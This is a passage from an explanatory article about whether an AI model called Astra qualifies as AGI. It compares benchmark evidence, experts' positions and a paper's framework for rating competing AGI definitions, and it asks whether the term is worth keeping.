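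| Exams | 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions | Would almost certainly pass the bar exam, which is weak evidence of generality | Evidence from outside exams |
| Paid work | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index | Not met | Physical work; whole jobs; jobs that are new to the system |
| Decisive tests | Helped to improve two results about prime numbers | Undecided | Trials of Astra itself on most of the proposed tests |

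**Breadth.** Nobody has published an AGI Score for Astra, but a lack of lasting memory would probably keep it below 100%. A model whose parameters stay fixed after release would score zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tests, which would limit its total to 90% even with full marks in the other nine domains. Astra has useful workarounds of a kind that those tests exclude. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long project. It can also use very long inputs, and scored 96.3% on a test of finding details in inputs of about half a million to a million tokens.

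**Learning.** Later models have strengthened the case that language models can learn from few examples. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and got much better at a board game with practice. A good next step would be the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, proposed by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe and included in AGI Society's comparison. A computer generates new interactive environments for the test, so developers can't prepare a system for each one. The test can also assess systems that differ greatly in speed and ability.

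**Exams.** OpenAI's results include an example of why exam scores are a poor guide to other abilities. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 95.3% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, slightly more than Claude Fable 5.1's 93.7%. On the programming tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8%, nearly three times Gemini's 19.1%.

**Paid work.** Claude Fable 5.2 has since nearly doubled Astra's score on the Remote Labor Index, but the verdict stands because it still failed most of the projects.

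Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, but that it works faster. An employer might say that a system that does the same work in a tenth of the time outperforms the worker. The Charter's wording allows this reading, although Goertzel clearly didn't mean his remark as evidence of AGI.

Some economists look for signs of AGI in financial markets instead. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, while firms that expect huge returns want to borrow more, and both push rates up. But interest rates reflect what investors expect of the economy, so they might not rise even if a general system existed. Investors could overlook the system, or correctly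 expect laws and slow adoption to limit its effect.

**Decisive tests.** AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test. Astra would probably do at least as well in conversation as GPT-4.5 did, but that is a prediction. The ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet also remain undecided.

The best evidence of Astra's originality is in mathematics. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240, and Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. If $p_n$ is the $n$th prime, the new result is

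$$\liminf_{n \to \infty}\,(p_{n+1} - p_n) \le 186$$

In other words, there are always more neighbouring primes with a gap of 186 or less, however far one goes along the number line. The twin prime conjecture is that the same holds for a gap of 2. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps, which had not changed for more than 80 years. These are real discoveries, but they answer questions that mathematicians had already asked, and Goertzel still thinks the model lacks a creative spark.

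### Already here, here now or not yet

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, so they would not date it to September 2026. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to a much broader range of abilities. A model can also use other software for tasks it does poorly, so its range keeps growing.

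This position is consistent, and it keeps the original contrast between general and narrow systems. Its disadvantage is that "AGI" then covers such a wide range of ability that people can't tell from the label alone what a system can do. GPT-4 would qualify with an AGI Score of 27%, and so would a model that can prove new theorems.

Forrester argues that current models have only just qualified as AGI. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It credits Astra with building tools because the model wrote its own programs while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. It thinks Astra barely meets the learning requirement, since what the model learns in a game disappears when the run ends. It considers collaboration the weakest of the three abilities. Astra can ask what a user wants, but it doesn't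 adapt to that person over months as a colleague would.

To its credit, Forrester published its criteria a year before applying them. But its definition of AGI requires autonomy and work across domains, while its first stage, "competent AGI", conflicts with this by requiring a system to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision. A specialized program with a careful supervisor might reach this stage, so the verdict that AGI is "just barely competent" depends on a standard that hardly tests for generality.

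Those who answer "not yet" have different reasons, and no single result would satisfy them all. Walsh expects simple failures, which developers could fix one by one. Marcus wants evidence that Astra's abilities hold up in open-ended situations, which months of ordinary use might provide. Joscha Bach objects to how much text and computing power the models need, so a higher score from a larger model would not answer his objection.

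### A framework for judging definitions

People in this argument often agree about what a model did and disagree about whether it counts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a procedure for such disputes. It assesses the definitions instead of the systems. An evaluator rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

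- **A clear test.** Competent evaluators could agree on whether a system had passed.
- **Breadth.** The definition fixes a wide range of domains in advance, or requires a system to cope with conditions nobody prepared it for.
- **Autonomy.** The definition specifies whether a system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Comparison.** The definition identifies the standard or the group of people that a system has to match.
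- **Stability.** The same rule gives comparable results over time, and nobody can change it after seeing the scores.

The evaluator then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change the rule. The evaluator does not rate these answers, because a definition may be good even if its author profits from it. There is also no total score, because a total would hide the differences the procedure is meant to reveal.

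Aguilera Briones applied the five criteria to a leading example of each main kind of definition. The last column shows how far each kind would support a common argument from 2023 to 2025, that language models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Were the models of 2024–25 AGI? |
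|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Replacing human labour (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence from the labour market |
| Place on a scale (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Only "Emerging" |
| Profile of mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
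| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The definitions lead to different verdicts because they measure different things. Suppose two people argue about who is better at languages, a woman who grew up speaking six or a man who speaks two but picks up a new one in months. They could agree on all the facts and still disagree. More tests wouldn't help until they decided whether "better" meant speaking more languages or learning them faster.

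Two definitions can both refer to a "well-educated adult" and still set different tests. One may require a model to beat that adult on many separate tasks, while the other requires it to match the adult across a whole range of abilities. A model with excellent knowledge and no lasting memory can pass the first test and fail the second. In surveys of AI experts, similar definitions also get different forecasts. The median forecast in Aguilera Briones's paper is 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. It is hard to see why full automation would take another 69 years once machines could do every task better and more cheaply.

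Newer results have weakened the table's "no" under efficient learning. That verdict relied on the best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, which solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The competition was already a poor guide to the best models because commercial ones can't enter, and Astra has since scored 95.0% on the same benchmark. Someone who uses Chollet's definition can still say Astra isn't AGI, but now needs a different reason, such as its lack of practice at open-ended tasks or the cost of its training. The "no" under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is safer as long as models cannot store new memories.

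The procedure has limits. Aguilera Briones chose and rated the definitions alone, and concedes that nobody has checked whether other evaluators would give the same ratings. The criteria also suit one purpose, letting the public settle whether a system qualifies. A forecaster might prefer a definition that is easy to graph, and a safety regulator might want one that gives a warning too early rather than too late.

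Brockman's and Huang's statements would do badly under this procedure because they contain nothing to rate. But the questions about who benefits and who decides still apply, and they matter most to governments that adopt definitions from abroad. If a country uses a foreign company's definition of "general AI" in a law, the company can affect when the law applies by revising the definition. Aguilera Briones argues that such countries need the expertise to challenge a definition, even if they can't afford to build the models.

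### Whether to drop the term

Some people think the term AGI does more harm than good. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to ACS, and Siegler thinks Brockman used it for marketing. Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term because nobody can define or measure it. Others suspect that companies like it because a vague goal makes it easy to announce progress.

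A deeper objection is that people disagree about AGI because they value different abilities. Johnson complains that OpenAI's Charter puts economic productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. Someone who shares that view and someone who doesn't could study the same test results and still disagree about whether a system had reached AGI, and more precise measurement would clarify their disagreement without resolving it.

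People who want to drop the term "AGI" can point to decisions already made without it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. Fried explains that such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release to do more safety testing, and it limited access to the model's most dangerous abilities. Deciding whether Astra was an AGI wasn't necessary for these decisions and wouldn't have helped OpenAI make them.

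A list of specific abilities covers only the ones somebody thought to include. The question behind the word "general" is how a system will handle tasks nobody listed, and that question would remain even if everyone stopped saying AGI. This is a good reason to keep measuring breadth and learning, though people could report the results without declaring whether a system is AGI.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that a vague boundary is harmless from far away but matters as one approaches it. In 2019, every definition in this debate would have excluded the best language models, so the differences between the definitions had little practical effect. Astra meets some of them but not others, so whether it counts as AGI now depends on which definition is used.

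This matters little if Brockman and a critic only use the word "AGI" differently in conversation. But if a contract, law or safety promise takes effect when AGI arrives, its writers need to choose a threshold before a system gets close, because afterwards everyone will know which choice favours them. The right threshold also depends on its purpose. A rule that triggers extra safety checks should apply early, because an unnecessary check does less harm than a missed danger, while a rule that releases a large payment should require much stronger proof.
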